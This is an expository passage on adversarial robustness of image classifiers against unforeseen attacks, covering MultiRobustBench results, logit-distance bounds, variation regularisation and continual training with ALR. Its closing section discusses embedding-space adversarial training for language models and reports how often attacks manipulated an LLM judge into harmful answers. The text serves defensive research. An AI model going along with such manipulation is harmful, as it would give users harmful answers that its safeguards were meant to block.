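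Some attacks are so strong that no model could do well against them, so the benchmark scores a model's accuracy on each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The best average score was 67.76, but the highest score any model achieved on its worst attack was 3.30. Since the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even this model was at most 3.3% accurate on its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would reduce accuracy further.

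A network trained on all three norms with additional data had the highest average. A TRADES network trained only in $\ell_2$ with a million generated images came second, at 65.44. Training on more norms therefore helped little on average. Spatial attacks were the hardest to defend against, and no model scored above 38.48 on elastic distortion or 50.35 on StAdv.

Methods that raise accuracy on RobustBench are much less reliable against attacks not used in training. In separate experiments with LPIPS training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Generated data raised the average score but left the worst score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst score, mainly because of elastic distortion. Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy for leading RobustBench models, so a high rank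 for one norm is poor evidence of general robustness.

### Bounding the drop by distances between logits

A penalty could help with unknown attacks if it limited how far any small change can move the network's output. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal make this precise for a training attack $S$ and a stronger test attack $T$ that includes every change in $S$. If the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the Euclidean distance between logits, then

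$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x',x''\in T(x)}\|z(x')-z(x'')\|_2\Big],$$

where $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average worst-case losses. The expected distance on the right is the variation of the network under $T$. For cross-entropy $\rho$ is $\sqrt2$, so a variation of 0.5 limits the extra loss to about 0.71.

The defender doesn't know $T$ and can only reduce the variation under $S$. This helps against $T$ if some increasing function, called an expansion function, converts a small variation under $S$ into a limit on the variation under $T$. For a linear network and a larger budget in the same norm, the function is simple because doubling the budget doubles the variation. For deep networks, nobody has proved that a useful one exists. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks, a linear expansion function with a fairly small slope was enough for the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks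 tested.

Their method, variation regularisation, adds the variation under $S$ to the adversarial training loss. Computing this penalty involves searching for the two altered versions of an image whose logits are furthest apart, whereas TRADES compares an altered image with the clean one. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last four columns, an image counts as correct only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack.

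| Training | Clean | Training attack | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, no penalty | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $\ell_2$, penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$, no penalty | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$, penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

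The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points with $\ell_2$ training and 9.9 with $\ell_\infty$ training. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained in $\ell_\infty$, it lowered clean accuracy by 13.2 points and raised union accuracy from 1.1% to 14.7%. The gains of 6 or 7 points at larger budgets are the most trustworthy, because they were measured with AutoAttack. The largest gains are against StAdv, which AutoAttack doesn't cover.

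The penalty can reduce clean accuracy less when combined with training on LPIPS attacks. In one setting, it raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%, although accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks each fell by about 7 points. Another network trained this way ranks first in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, with a score of 3.30.

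### Adding attacks over time

In continual robust training, the defender starts with one known attack and fine-tunes the network whenever a new one appears. The danger is that each round undoes earlier robustness. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues extend the bound to two attacks $C_1$ and $C_2$, neither of which needs to include the other:

$$L_1-L_2\le \frac Mn\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D .$$

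The proof compares each attacked image with the clean image. The difference in loss is at most $M$ times the distance between the two attacked logits, and that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits. The term $D$ accounts for the sampling error from using $n$ images. With 50,000 images and a loss between 0 and 1, $D$ is about 0.006 at 95% confidence.

This bound can guide the design of a penalty, but it does not guarantee accuracy. It requires a loss that is bounded and smooth in the logits. Cross-entropy is unbounded and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary, so neither meets the requirement. Shrinking the logits also lowers the distances without correcting any errors, as with adversarial logit pairing. The new penalty, adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR), is safer because it is used alongside full adversarial training and its attack maximises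 the distance being penalised.

With $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10, ALR raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.0% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, from 44.9% to 65.5% against ReColor and from 2.1% to 48.2% against StAdv. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and reported training time about doubled, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. The StAdv gain depends heavily on the penalty weight, since halving it gave only 17.4% accuracy in a separate comparison. The StAdv and ReColor attacks ran for only 20 steps, so stronger versions might remove part of the improvement.

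Fine-tuning on StAdv alone then reduced $\ell_2$ accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 points with it. After two more attacks, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor, these were the results:

| Training | Clean | Average of four attacks | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the max strategy | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning on one sampled attack per batch, with ALR | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
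| From scratch with the max strategy | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Without ALR, fine-tuning on sampled attacks reached 29.4% union accuracy, so the penalty added 5.5 points. But max fine-tuning without any penalty reached slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time. ALR had higher clean accuracy and quicker updates, taking 3.4 hours for the last attack compared with 8.5 for max fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better.

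Even random noise can improve robustness to attacks the model has not yet been trained against. Penalising the distance between clean and noisy logits during $\ell_\infty$ training raised StAdv accuracy from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 10 points and clean accuracy by 7. During fine-tuning, noise penalties often reduced union accuracy. With any of these penalties, union accuracy over all twelve attacks stayed below 9%, which is worse than guessing.

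### Language models

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can carry adversarial training over by changing these numbers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(\theta,\,e(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $e(x)$ contains the embeddings of the text $x$. PGD works here as it does on images. A smoothness penalty can likewise compare the model's predictions for the next token with and without $\delta$.

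The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text, so an attacker who can only type can't use them. Replacing one word may move an embedding much further than $\epsilon$, and inserting a sentence changes the length of the input, so the difference is no longer a vector of fixed size. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, considers it difficult to transfer the image framework directly because tokens are discrete and the model generates text one token at a time. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, so one early change can redirect the whole answer.

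Researchers first used embedding-space training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and later to make chat models harder to manipulate into harmful answers. It avoids slowly searching through possible wordings and can make familiar attacks less successful, but it has not made language models reliably robust. The strongest defence Maloyan reports for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, is a majority vote among seven different models, which involves no training. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time when Gemma-3-4B judged other models' answers on its own, and 19.3% of the time when the seven models voted.

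The argument behind the logit-distance bound also applies to text, because it does not assume that the inputs are images. However, penalising logit distances under small embedding changes protects against rewritten prompts only if small distances under those changes imply small distances under rewriting, which the measurements on CIFAR-10 cannot establish.
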